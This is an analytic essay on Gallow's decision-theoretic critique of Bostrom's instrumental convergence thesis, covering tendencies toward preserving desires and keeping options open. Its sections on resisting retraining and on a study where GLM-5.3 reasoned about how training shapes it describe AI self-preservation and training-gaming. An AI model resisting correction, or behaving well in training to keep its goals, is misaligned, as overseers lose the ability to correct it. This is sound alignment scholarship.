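# Gallow on desire preservation and keeping options open as convergent tendencies

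## How does Gallow test for convergent tendencies, and why does he find none toward power or resources?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying alive or gathering resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form, and it underlies much of the worry that a very capable AI would be dangerous almost whatever it wanted. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow tests the idea with decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He considers a perfectly rational agent whose desires are chosen at random. If Bostrom is right, some of its choices should still be predictable. Gallow finds that some are, but mostly not the ones on Bostrom's list. He finds no general tendency toward survival, resources, technology or power. He does find a tendency toward choices that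 leave less to chance and, in decisions with several stages, tendencies toward keeping one's desires and keeping options open.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power. Together, the theses make even an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi look threatening, because it would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove whatever might interfere. Humans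 might interfere, and they are also made of atoms the agent could use. In a 2014 book, Bostrom sketched an argument from these theses to the conclusion that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe. Gallow asks whether any version of the convergence thesis is both true and strong enough to support that conclusion.

### Worth having and worth pursuing

Bostrom's definition combines two claims. The first is about what would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, and the second, which Bostrom introduces with the word "implying", is about what agents are likely to pursue. Gallow separates them. A billion dollars might well help Gallow's projects, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the money is not worth the years it would take and the attempt could easily fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what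 it would take to get, how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be and what else one could be doing. Gallow tests only the claim about pursuit, because only that claim bears on what a superintelligence would actually do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, builds on the same distinction.

Bostrom considered costs, and one footnote gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain. But he expected costs to fall steeply for a superintelligence with mature technology. Once it could build self-replicating space probes, a single launch would be enough to harvest much of the observable universe. Gallow replies to arguments of this kind that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the costs will be low for a superintelligence has already assumed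 something about its desires, which the orthogonality thesis forbids. This reply is a little too simple, because physics ensures that energy spent on a probe is energy the agent cannot spend elsewhere. Still, physics does not determine the full cost, since an agent might also mind the launch itself or the delay.

Power has to be defined carefully, because some definitions make its value trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then more of it is useful by definition. Gallow points out that birthday candles you could have without giving anything up are useful in the same sense, yet nobody predicts that robots will wield them.

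In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a related difficulty: the claim that gathering resources "promotes" almost any goal needs an account of what promoting a goal is. On the probabilistic account Sharadin thinks best, an act promotes a goal only compared with some other act. Having extreme resources rather than none would help with nearly any goal, but having extreme rather than moderate resources would not, since a stick of gum, for example, is as easy to buy with one dollar as with a million.

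### The model

Gallow's agent is called Sia, a superintelligent and perfectly rational agent about whose desires we know nothing. The model has three ingredients.

- **Worlds.** A world W is a complete way things might turn out, for all Sia knows. Gallow assumes that there are finitely many.
- **Desires.** A function D gives each world a number, D(W), which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia's desires.
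- **Probabilities.** For each available act A, P_A(W) is how likely world W is on the supposition that Sia does A.

The expected utility of A is the sum, over all worlds, of D(W) × P_A(W). If an act has a 60% chance of leading to a world Sia values at 10 and a 40% chance of leading to one it values at 5, its expected utility is 8. Sia picks the act with the highest expected utility. Decision theorists disagree about whether P_A should be an ordinary conditional probability or the probability of what the act would cause, but the results hold either way.

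Gallow calls Sia's desires *sampled randomly* when an outsider's uncertainty about them meets three conditions. First, the expected value of D(W) is the same for every world; call it μ. Second, the uncertainty is symmetric, so a world is as likely to score some amount above μ as the same amount below. Third, the scores are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives you no information about how much it likes the others. A technical continuity condition also rules out ties. For one result, Gallow needs the stronger assumption that the scores are independent draws from a single normal distribution (a bell curve). Sia's desires are then *sampled normally*.

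Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are random. One might doubt that clever technology has to want anything, or expect that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something unrelated. Gallow calls both concerns fair but sets them aside to address Bostrom's argument on its own terms.

Gallow sees a natural way to spread probability over desires, but not over all the decisions an agent might face. So each result in this framework holds either in every decision of some kind or in a particular decision that Gallow has stipulated. No result can establish what holds in most of the situations Sia will meet.

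Gallow also distinguishes small-world from grand-world decisions. In a small-world decision, two different acts could produce the same world, so the description of a world leaves out at least which act Sia chose. In a grand-world decision, each world can result from only one act, so Sia may care about the act itself. Suppose that for every world, some act is certain to produce it, and that one further act might produce any of them. In the small-world version, no desires make the gamble strictly better than all the certain acts, because some certain act delivers Sia's favourite world. In the grand-world version, Sia might like not knowing what comes next and so prefer the gamble. Gallow mostly assumes grand worlds because he takes the real world to be one. A Sia that loves calculating pi might not want to stop to dismantle humanity, and a model should not rule that preference out in advance.

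Gallow gives two preliminary results. Proposition 1 is that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each. Proposition 2 is that in a grand-world decision, every act is the single best choice for infinitely many desires. For any act A, one such desire gives the same high score to every world in which Sia does A and the same low score to every other world. Neither result undermines Bostrom's claim, because he said only that the convergent means are *likely* to be pursued.

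### Between any two acts, a coin toss

According to Proposition 3, if Sia's desires are sampled randomly, they are exactly as likely to favour act A over act B as B over A. This holds for any two acts in any one-off decision, whether the worlds are small or grand.

Gallow's proof uses characteristic functions, but the basic idea is to reverse Sia's desires. If each world's score is measured as a distance above or below μ, the gap in expected utility between A and B is the sum of those distances, each weighted by P_A(W) − P_B(W). Reversing the sign of every distance therefore reverses the sign of the gap, and symmetry and independence together make the reversed desires exactly as probable as the originals. For example, suppose A leads to world 1 for certain, B leads to world 2 or world 3 with equal probability, and Sia scores the three worlds at +3, +1 and −2. A is worth 3 and B is worth −0.5,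 so A is better by 3.5. With the signs reversed, the scores are −3, −1 and +2, and B is better by 3.5. In the same way, for every set of desires that favours seizing the power grid over leaving it alone, there is an equally probable set that favours leaving it alone.

Comparing acts in pairs is enough when the menu has only two, but in a larger menu an act can win half of its pairwise comparisons and still be chosen over all the others more or less often than its rivals are. Gallow therefore calls an act convergent, in a weak sense, if random desires pick it from a menu of n acts with a probability greater than 1/n. He calls this a "bias", though "tendency" is less loaded. An act can have such a tendency and still be unlikely, just as people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but very unlikely to say either.

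Under Proposition 5, each act in a grand-world decision with n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four. To be chosen, an act has to beat n − 1 rivals. It beats each of them half the time, and having beaten some makes it more likely to beat the rest, so multiplying the halves together gives a minimum. This minimum falls quickly as acts are added, and with ten acts it is about 0.2%, compared with an equal share of 10%. It applies to every act, so if one of three acts is a catastrophe, an agent with random desires has at least a 25% chance of choosing it.

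Proposition 3 also implies that no act in a one-off decision can be more likely than not to win. To win, an act has to beat every rival, and it beats any given rival only half the time.

### Leaving less to chance

Proposition 4 identifies a tendency between the floor and the ceiling. If desires are sampled from a normal distribution, then in a grand-world decision, the less an act leaves to chance, the more likely it is to be chosen.

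The magnitude of P_A measures how chancy an act is. It is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities that the act gives to each world. An act that leads for certain to one world has magnitude 1, a fifty-fifty act has magnitude √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, and an act spread evenly over a hundred worlds has magnitude 0.1. Under normal sampling, the spread of an outsider's uncertainty about an act's expected utility is proportional to this magnitude. The expected utility of a certain act varies as much as the utility of a single world, while that of a chancy act varies less because it averages over several worlds, whose high and low utilities partly cancel.

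With only two acts, the difference in spread doesn't affect how often Sia chooses each one. The act with the wider spread wins or loses by more, but it still wins half the time. Adding a third act makes spread matter, because Sia chooses only the act that comes first. The blended act tends to fall in the middle, so it often comes second. The certain act comes both first and last more often, so Sia is more likely to choose it.

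With one certain act and two fifty-fifty acts, the certain act comes out best about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%, where equal shares would be 33%. Gallow's own illustration, with three bell curves of different widths, gives 38%, 33% and 29%. These departures from equal shares are small, but the theorem allows larger ones. If one certain act is compared with many acts that each scatter over millions of worlds, its chance of being best approaches the maximum of one half. The size of the tendency depends on how much the acts differ in how widely they scatter, and nobody has measured that for any realistic decision.

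Gallow sees no general connection between acquiring resources or technology and leaving less to chance, though Bostrom's defenders might hope for one. He suspects that some items on Bostrom's list instead leave more to chance. A Sia that enhances its own cognition cannot foresee what the enhanced Sia will choose, so enhancement seems to leave more to chance. New technology has unpredictable results. If Sia is a novel and disruptive presence in the world, even its survival may leave more to chance than its destruction would. Wiping out humanity might make later history easier to predict, but what matters is how predictable all of history is given the act, including how people respond to the attempt.

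These are plausibility arguments, and they are open to dispute. Control over matter and energy is partly the ability to make a chosen outcome nearly certain, so a plan to gather resources and then bring about one exact outcome could leave little to chance. Gallow shows that nobody has established the link, but not that it is absent.

### How much does Gallow deny?

Gallow states the negative result more strongly in the introduction than in the closing discussion. He first writes that if Sia's desires are random, "we should not give better than even odds" to Sia making choices that promote its survival, cognitive enhancement, technological innovation or resource acquisition. Later, he claims only that for most of Bostrom's means, "there are decisions in which" random desires give Sia no better than an even chance of pursuing them.

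Gallow evidently uses "even odds" to mean an equal share, because he also says that the three tendencies he accepts have "better than even odds". Read literally, the introduction's claim is true but empty for single acts, since the ceiling of one half applies to every act, including those that leave less to chance. For kinds of act, the literal claim can be false. If Sia survives on three of the four acts on some menu, and the four are equally chancy, then it survives 75% of the time.

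Even on that reading, the two statements differ greatly. Suppose a superintelligence might face any of a thousand decisions. The introduction reads as a claim that, in general, resource-seeking choices get no more than their share. The closing sentence would be true even if only one decision showed no tendency and the other 999 showed a strong one. Bostrom could accept that, since he claimed convergence only for "a wide range of situations". So the closing sentence alone cannot support the verdict just before it, that the thesis is "mostly false". Gallow also cannot argue that the decisions without a tendency are the common ones, because the framework puts no probabilities on decisions.

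Proposition 3 does hold everywhere, but it only compares one act with one other act, or one complete plan with one other plan. Readers pressed Gallow on this point when he posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, in 2023. One of them proposed a test case in which a world is described by a thousand numbers and lasts a million time steps. An agent can either make small edits to the numbers from the start or first improve its technology and then make edits ten times as large. The reader thought that most random desires would surely favour improving the technology first. Gallow answered that any two complete plans are still equally likely to be preferred, and that two tendencies conflict here, since early moves that open up more choices begin more plans, but the power-seeking plans are less predictable. He wrote "I've no idea" about which tendency would win in this decision. The reader replied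 that the even split between single plans was beside the point, because the question was whether the best plan usually *begins* with better technology, and it could do so almost always even if every pair of plans were evenly matched.

The reader's logic is right, but whether the example works depends on the independence assumption. The reader stipulated that outcomes are certain and that improving technology leaves the number of available actions unchanged. If we add Gallow's independent, normally sampled desires and grand worlds, each plan leads to its own world, every world is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, and as many plans begin with technology as with any other first move. Sia then has no tendency to start with technology. Other readers of the draft said that any realistic agent would value similar worlds similarly. If Sia does, plans made of small changes lead to similar worlds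 that Sia values about equally, while large changes lead to some much better worlds and some much worse ones. Because Sia can choose among them, the wider range is an advantage, and Sia becomes more likely to start with technology. Proposition 3 still holds, because the mirror argument works whenever the flipped desires are as probable as the originals, even without independence. However, we can no longer learn much from it about first moves.

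Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes Gallow's case as "primarily negative", meaning that Gallow finds a lack of support for convergent power-seeking but does not claim to give a comprehensive argument against it. That description fits the closing sentence of Gallow's paper much better than the introduction.

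## Why would an agent with random desires tend to keep those desires?

Gallow finds that random desires tend to favour only one of the five means on Bostrom's list, which is keeping one's final goals. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to pursue its present goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips and considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The AI can judge the switch only by its current goal, so it asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is usually the paperclip goal.

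This reasoning applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns more. Bostrom thinks that, for software, keeping final goals is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can switch bodies or copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on.

Bostrom also allows exceptions. If others can inspect an agent's goals, it might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that they will trust it with deals they would otherwise refuse. Others might also treat it differently depending on its goals. In an extreme case from the 2021 paper, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems instead, and giving in could then be the best way to get paperclips made. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.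 Or it might discard part of its goals because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. So an agent has a general reason to keep its goals but may also have reasons to change them, and the informal argument leaves open how often the reasons to change are stronger.

### One outcome against the better of two

Gallow's example has two stages. First, Sia either keeps its desires or replaces them with new ones. Then it picks one of two prizes, a or b. Sia knows that it would pick a if it had the new desires. In this example, Sia is what decision theorists call a sophisticated chooser, which means it predicts its own later choices and takes them into account when deciding what to do now.

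In the small-world version, Sia cares only about which of two prizes, a or b, it ends up with, and if it changed its desires it would choose a. If its present desires favour a, it gets a either way and is indifferent between keeping and changing them. If they favour b, it does better by keeping them. Random desires favour each prize half the time, so keeping them is strictly better half the time and changing them is never strictly better. If Sia settles ties by tossing a coin, it keeps its desires 75% of the time.

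The small-world version might seem to rig the result, because it doesn't let Sia care about the change itself. In the grand-world version it can. There are now four worlds:

- W_ka, where Sia keeps its desires and gets a
- W_kb, where it keeps them and gets b
- W_ca, where it changes them and gets a
- W_cb, where it changes them and gets b

The last of these never happens, because a changed Sia takes a. So changing desires is certain to lead to W_ca, while keeping them leads to whichever of W_ka and W_kb Sia likes better.

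Suppose Sia currently values keeping its desires and getting a (W_ka) at 2, keeping them and getting b (W_kb) at 7, and changing them and getting a (W_ca) at 5. Sia would rather get a with new desires than with its old ones, but it keeps its old desires because it can then take b.

Gallow says only that Sia is "more than 50%" likely to keep its desires here. If the three scores come independently from the same distribution, the exact probability is two in three. The three worlds can then be ranked in six equally likely orders, and Sia changes its desires only in the two where W_ca comes top. This is compatible with even odds between any two worlds, because W_ca has to beat both W_ka and W_kb for Sia to change its desires.

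With m prizes to choose from later, the same reasoning gives a probability of m/(m + 1), which is 90% for nine prizes. With only one prize, there is no later choice to protect, and the probability is 50%.

Sia tends to keep its desires because changing them means losing control of its later choice, not because the model gives it any general attachment to them. If Sia could adopt the new desires and also bind its later self to take b, W_cb would be possible again, each option would offer the better of two worlds, and the odds of keeping its desires would return to 50%.

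### How large is the tendency?

The tendency to keep desires can be very strong. Suppose Sia has ten yes-or-no choices ahead of it, and each combination leads to a different world. If it keeps its desires, it gets the best of 1,024 worlds. If the alternative is a single change of desires with one known result, and the worlds' scores are identically distributed, keeping its desires wins about 99.9% of the time. That is far higher than Gallow's "more than 50%" would lead a reader to expect, but the number depends heavily on how we set up the decision.

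One assumption, which Gallow's definition of random sampling does not require, is that the scores are equally spread out. Suppose we think Sia might love or hate having its desires altered, but we have no idea which. W_ca's score then varies far more than the others. If the scores are normal and W_ca's spread is ten times that of the other two, Sia keeps its desires only about 52% of the time. In the limiting case, where W_ca's score always lies further from the mean than the others ever do, the odds are exactly even, so random sampling alone doesn't quite guarantee "more than 50%".

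Relaxing the independence assumption brings the probability back to about 75%. In the grand-world calculation, how much Sia likes a with its old desires is unrelated to how much it likes a with new ones. It seems more plausible that Sia would care mostly about which prize it gets and only a little about which desires it has. It would then nearly always keep its desires when it prefers b, and keep them about half the time when it prefers a, since its small preferences about its desires would settle the choice.

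How likely Sia is to keep its desires also depends on how many ways it could change them. Suppose there are two prizes, and Sia could modify itself in ten ways, each leading to a different world. Sia can then reach twelve worlds, only two of them by keeping its desires. If the worlds' scores are identically distributed, Sia keeps its desires 2/12 of the time, or about 17%. That is still a tendency in Gallow's sense, since each act would have a probability of about 9% if all eleven were equally likely, and keeping is twice as likely as any particular modification. But Sia will probably change its desires in some way.

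There are also decisions in which changing one's goals is the best way to achieve them. Gallow describes two buttons that Sia can press repeatedly. Pressing the left one makes Sia want only to press the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right one makes it want only to press the left one. Sia starts out wanting only to press the left button. If it does, its desires will switch with each press and it will alternate between the buttons, so half of its presses will be on the left. If it refused ever to change its desires, it could never press the left button.

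Without probabilities over decisions, Gallow cannot say that in most decisions an agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. He claims only that this is true in "a great many decisions", because he thinks the mechanism in the two-prize example carries over to many others. That seems right wherever changing its desires would lead the agent to choose differently later.

### Would Sia resist retraining?

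The obvious application is to an AI whose developers want to switch it off and alter its goals. Gallow accepts that Sia may be unlikely to allow this, insofar as it is likely to preserve its desires. Gallow finds a further step "far from clear", namely that Sia is more likely to exterminate humanity because humans will always be able to threaten its desires. Depending on what Sia wants, humans might threaten its desires in some ways and help satisfy them in others. Other tendencies might also outweigh this one in a realistic decision. And even if this tendency makes Sia *more* likely to exterminate humanity, it does not follow that Sia is likely to do so.

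The two-prize example also assumes that keeping one's desires requires no sacrifice and is certain to succeed, neither of which would be true of resisting one's developers. Suppose resistance works half the time, and otherwise leads to a third world in which Sia has resisted and been retrained anyway. If all the scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the probability that Sia resists falls from 67% to about 59%. The less likely resistance is to work, the closer this probability gets to 50%. Sia also still has only two options here. A real AI might also be able to negotiate, comply for now or ask for a delay, and it would choose violence only if it preferred violence to all of those as well.

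Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much the informal argument establishes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent may have many final goals, and that self-preservation might help with one of them but conflict with another, such as respecting human preferences. Without assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one matters to the agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will try to preserve itself. Nor does it follow that the agent will try to preserve its goals, since an agent that also cares about its developers' wishes might let them retrain it.

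*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow that resistance to shutdown needs no assumption about how goals are distributed, because switching an agent off too early makes any goal that takes time less likely to be achieved. The argument works for goals that need the agent to keep running, but a Sia with random desires may have no such goals and might be content to stop. The paper also concedes that knowing the direction of the effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction", which is close to Gallow's own distinction between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will pursue.

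### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject even this item on Bostrom's list. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

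Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever she is offered it. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. By Tuesday she no longer has the goal, so she doesn't fail to pursue it by turning down the cake. On Monday she has no cake to eat, so she doesn't fail then either.

One objection is that Ronya goes wrong on Monday, when she still has the goal and knowingly sets herself up to miss the cake. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure now that you will lack a means you need later. But they make an exception when that means is the goal itself, because any failure can come only after the agent no longer has the goal.

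One reader answered this in a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, using a version of another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The reader argued that someone is means-irrational when they fail to take a necessary means to a goal they have, not when they fail to achieve the goal. On this view, Marian is means-irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants the wall to be blue.

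The reader's reply is persuasive if wanting a blue wall means wanting it to be blue on the second day, whatever one wants by then. Desires in Gallow's model are of this kind. The function D scores complete worlds, including everything that happens after a change of desires, and Sia uses its present D to compare them. In the earlier example, W_kb scored 7 and W_ca scored 5. Choosing to change would lead to a world two points worse by the desires Sia has when it chooses, so the choice would be irrational for an expected-utility maximizer even if nothing went wrong later. The timing problem therefore does not undermine Gallow's derivation.

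His model also allows for agents like Ronya. If a Sia stops minding about missed cake in any world where it has given up the goal, its D gives those worlds a neutral score. Random sampling can produce such desires, as well as desires that strongly favour or oppose a change, and the two-thirds figure already averages over all of them.

Another commenter wrote the difference as two sums whose expected value an agent might maximize. The first, Σ V₀(sₜ), scores the state of the world at every later time t by the agent's current values. The second, Σ Vₜ(sₜ), scores each state by the values the agent will have at that time. An agent maximizing the first has a reason to protect its values, while an agent maximizing the second would, if it could, immediately give itself values that are very easy to satisfy. A different commenter suggested that the paper must be assuming an agent that either ignores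 the future or doesn't judge it by its current goal. Southan denied assuming either and said the point is only that abandoning a goal leaves nothing dissatisfied, even though it need not satisfy anything.

The disagreement is about what it means to have a goal, as Southan said in the discussion. Gallow's model doesn't describe an AI whose goals are things it pursues only while it has them, rather than preferences about the whole future. Rationality would permit such an AI either to keep its goals or to drop them, so we couldn't predict which it would do from its rationality alone. Southan nevertheless granted that preserving a goal "can be instrumentally rational, and usually is", and found it plausible that people will build AIs that protect their own values, because humans do and current systems seem to. That would be a reason to expect that the AIs we are likely to get will preserve their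 goals, but Bostrom's claim is broader and covers any superintelligence, however alien.

### Reasoning about training in a current model

There is now some evidence that trained models think about how training will change them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published with the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. They noticed this while reviewing transcripts from standard tests. They had not tried to elicit it, and the test environments did not mention training. In some cases, the model reasoned that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later, and it considered this when deciding what to do. It appeared to think it was protecting the goals its developers intended.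 Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use similar reasoning to preserve bad goals, by behaving well in training so that training doesn't change them. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of the model's attempts to earn reward during reinforcement learning. The kind of reasoning Bostrom described therefore does occur, at least occasionally. This finding doesn't test Gallow's result, which is about desires drawn at random, because training gave GLM-5.3 both its goals and its habits of reasoning about them.

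## Why would it tend to keep later options open, and is that a drive to survive or gain power?

An agent with random desires tends to keep them because it can then choose the best of several later outcomes instead of being limited to one. Similar reasoning applies even when the agent's desires would not change. Gallow argues that if only one of two acts leads to further choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to prefer that act. The details depend on how the agent plans ahead, and philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should do that.

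### Two ways of planning ahead

In the two-prize example, Sia was a sophisticated chooser, which plans around its own later choices. A resolute chooser instead starts by picking the best overall plan for what to do in each situation it might reach, and sticks to it even if another act looks better later. The two usually behave alike, but Gallow describes an odd decision, Pay for Ignorance, in which they act differently.

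In this decision, Sia wants only paperclips and values each one equally. At stage 1 it can hand over 90 paperclips or none, and at stage 2 it can hand over one or none. The day before, a predictor who is never wrong studied Sia's program. If the predictor foresaw that Sia would hand over a paperclip at stage 2, it gave Sia 100 paperclips in advance. Sia learns the prediction before stage 2 unless it hands over the 90 paperclips at stage 1.

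Suppose Sia always picks the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. While it doesn't know the prediction, it would be glad to learn that it pays the one paperclip, because that would mean it already has the 100. Once it knows the prediction, paying only loses it a paperclip. The best plan is therefore to keep the 90 and still pay the one, which leaves Sia with 99, and a resolute Sia follows that plan. A sophisticated Sia can't, because it foresees that it would refuse to pay once it knew the prediction, and so the predictor would have given it nothing. Instead, it pays 90 to stay ignorant, pays one more at stage 2, and ends up with 9.

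A Sia that could bind its later self, like Ulysses at the mast, would also get the 99, and it would behave just like a resolute chooser.

One reader of the draft Gallow posted in June 2023 thought this puzzle was a distraction from instrumental convergence. Gallow explained in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies* that the results for one-off decisions were meant to extend to longer ones. A resolute Sia in effect makes a single decision between whole plans, so everything Gallow proved about single acts applies to its plans. A sophisticated Sia makes a series of separate decisions, so extending the results to it requires a separate argument.

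### Take or Wait

Gallow's main example is a game in which a new prize comes up each day. Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are five prizes, a to e, and Sia gets e automatically if it turns down the other four. Suppose also that the scores Sia gives to the five possible worlds are independent draws from the same distribution.

A resolute Sia compares five plans. One takes option a on the first day, and the other four begin by waiting. Each plan is equally likely to be the best, so Sia waits on the first day 80% of the time.

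A sophisticated Sia reasons backwards, so it knows that if it waits, it will get whichever of b, c, d and e it likes best. It has an even chance of preferring a to any one of these but only a one-in-five chance of preferring a to all four, so it also waits 80% of the time. With a hundred prizes, both kinds of Sia would wait 99% of the time.

Jeremy Gillen, the reader who proposed the technology example on the forum, had asked for a result like this one about first moves. Gillen suggested calling a first move convergent if random desires favour it more often than its share of the available first moves. Waiting easily passes that test, even though every complete plan in the game is equally likely. Gallow's framework therefore allows strong predictions about first moves, but it gives no reason to think that gathering resources or improving technology resembles waiting in this game.

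Gallow warns that the tendency need not be the same size for the two kinds of chooser. It must be the same in this game because Sia's desires stay fixed and nobody is predicting its choices, so on each later day it will still want to follow the best plan. But suppose Sia's desires will change overnight, and tomorrow it will take b whatever it wants today. A sophisticated Sia then compares only a and b, and waits just half the time. A Sia that can bind its later self can still choose from all five prizes, and waits 80% of the time.

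Gallow also says that Sia favours acts with more choices after them only "all else equal", which excludes many cases. In Take or Wait, every plan is certain to lead to one particular world. In practice, waiting often makes the outcome less certain, which counts against waiting if desires are sampled from a normal distribution. Suppose a is still certain, but each later prize is a lottery spread evenly over a hundred worlds. Sia then waits only about 54% of the time. It still has as many choices ahead of it, but the value of each later prize is now an average over a hundred worlds. All four prizes are therefore worth close to the average, and Sia gains little from being able to choose among them.

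### When an extra option adds nothing

Even when chance plays the same part on both sides, counting options can mislead. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. If the agent goes up, it gets a lottery with a 1/2 chance of the first outcome, 1/3 of the second and 1/6 of the third. If it goes down, it can choose between two lotteries:

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
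| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down gives the agent more to choose from, yet a random agent is equally likely to go either way. The third outcome has the same probability whatever the agent chooses, so the choice depends only on which of the other two it prefers. An agent that prefers the first outcome goes up, and one that prefers the second goes down and takes the second lottery. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

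If the second lottery on the lower branch had instead given a 2/3 chance of the first outcome and a 1/6 chance of the second, every agent with a preference between those two outcomes would have chosen the lower branch. So adding an option to a branch can leave how often an agent chooses it unchanged, or it can make that choice nearly certain, and we can't tell which from the number of options.

Tarsney's example is a small-world decision, since all three lotteries lead to the same outcomes. In Gallow's grand worlds, each lottery would lead to different worlds, and a Sia with normally sampled desires would go down about 67% of the time. The example therefore doesn't refute Gallow, but it shows how much his result depends on sampling desires separately for each option's outcomes. For an agent that cares about what it gets and hardly at all about how it gets it, Tarsney's even split is closer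 to the truth.

### Russian roulette

Gallow describes a case in which the tendency to keep options open favors risking death, even though a dead agent has no options. Sia can take a safe option, which guarantees its survival and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again.

With only one round, Sia chooses once between two acts, so it is as likely to play as not. With a second round, playing has an advantage because Sia can choose again if it survives. If the scores are independent draws from one normal distribution, Sia plays in the first round about 64% of the time when there are two rounds and about 70% when there are three. Its overall chance of dying rises from about 8% with one round to about 15% with two.

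Gallow concludes that a tendency to make choices that *allow* more choices later is not a tendency to make choices that *guarantee* them. Playing may kill Sia, but it is the only way to reach the later choices, so the tendency is not one toward survival either.

Gallow says that a resolute Sia would be "much more likely" to play than to take the safe option, and that a sophisticated Sia would take the safe option more often than a resolute one. Both claims seem to come from treating a resolute Sia as equally likely to choose any plan. With ten rounds, ten of the eleven plans begin by playing, so the probability of playing would be 91%. But plans that play for longer leave more to chance, so the plans are not equally likely to be best. When Sia compares them by expected utility, the probability of playing levels off at around three quarters as the number of rounds grows, and it is the same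 whether Sia is resolute or sophisticated.

A more serious weakness is that the safe option ends the game, whereas an agent that turns down Russian roulette normally has the rest of its life ahead of it. Suppose instead that Sia plays at most once and that, if it is alive afterwards, it goes on to make ten yes-or-no choices, with each combination leading to a different world. In this version, playing gives Sia no extra options and carries a one-in-six risk of losing all ten choices. Sia takes the safe option about 87% of the time. Gallow has shown that keeping options open and staying alive can conflict, but his example doesn't show how often they do, and in ordinary circumstances survival is the main way an agent keeps its options.

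Tarsney makes the related argument that, with "a modicum of idealization", survival counts as a gain in power. A dead agent has only one lottery over outcomes, the one that follows from its doing nothing. A living agent can usually get roughly the same lottery by choosing to do nothing, and it can choose others too. The idealization is to ignore any difference between being dead and being alive but idle, a difference Gallow's Sia may care about a great deal. But Sia is as likely to prefer being alive as being dead, so this difference gives it no general reason to die, and it still has more worlds to choose from if it lives.

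Another argument for a drive to survive starts from the tendency to keep one's desires. Evan R. Murphy asked on the forum whether preserving a goal already requires preserving oneself, since a dead agent's goal has gone from something to nothing. Gallow replied that Sia's desires score whole histories of the world, including those in which it dies early or never exists. If Sia dies, it hasn't retained its desires, but it hasn't changed them either, and the tendency he had found was only against change. The derivation supports this answer. Sia had reason to avoid changing its desires because a later self would choose a when the present Sia wanted b. If Sia dies, no later self makes that choice. Death does end Sia's later choices, but that loss falls under the tendency to keep options open.

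### More choices without more power

Some writers define power as having more options, which would make the tendency toward more choices a tendency toward power by definition. Gallow resists this. More options take longer to think through, so it can be rational to prefer a curated list. An agent with far more options than everyone else may also provoke resentment and competition. These are reasons more options might not be worthwhile, but they don't settle whether Sia would tend to seek them, since random desires could make it like deliberation or conflict as easily as dislike them.

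A better reason is that Gallow's model counts trivial choices the same as important ones. Suppose Sia must choose between a locked room, where it will set each of ten light switches once, and an office, where it will make a single decision between war and peace. The room leads to 1,024 possible worlds and the office to two. If Sia's scores for all of these worlds are independent and identically distributed, it picks the room 99.8% of the time, even though picking the room isn't seeking power.

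This example also counts against Gallow's model, since few agents care as much about the pattern of the lights as about war and peace. If Sia hardly cares about the lights, all the worlds in the room are worth about the same to it, so it is comparing one outcome with the better of two, and it picks the office about two thirds of the time. An agent that values similar worlds similarly therefore tends to make choices that make a difference it cares about, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by seeking power. Gallow is right that a drive for options need not be a drive for power, but the two differ most when the agent's desires are least realistic.

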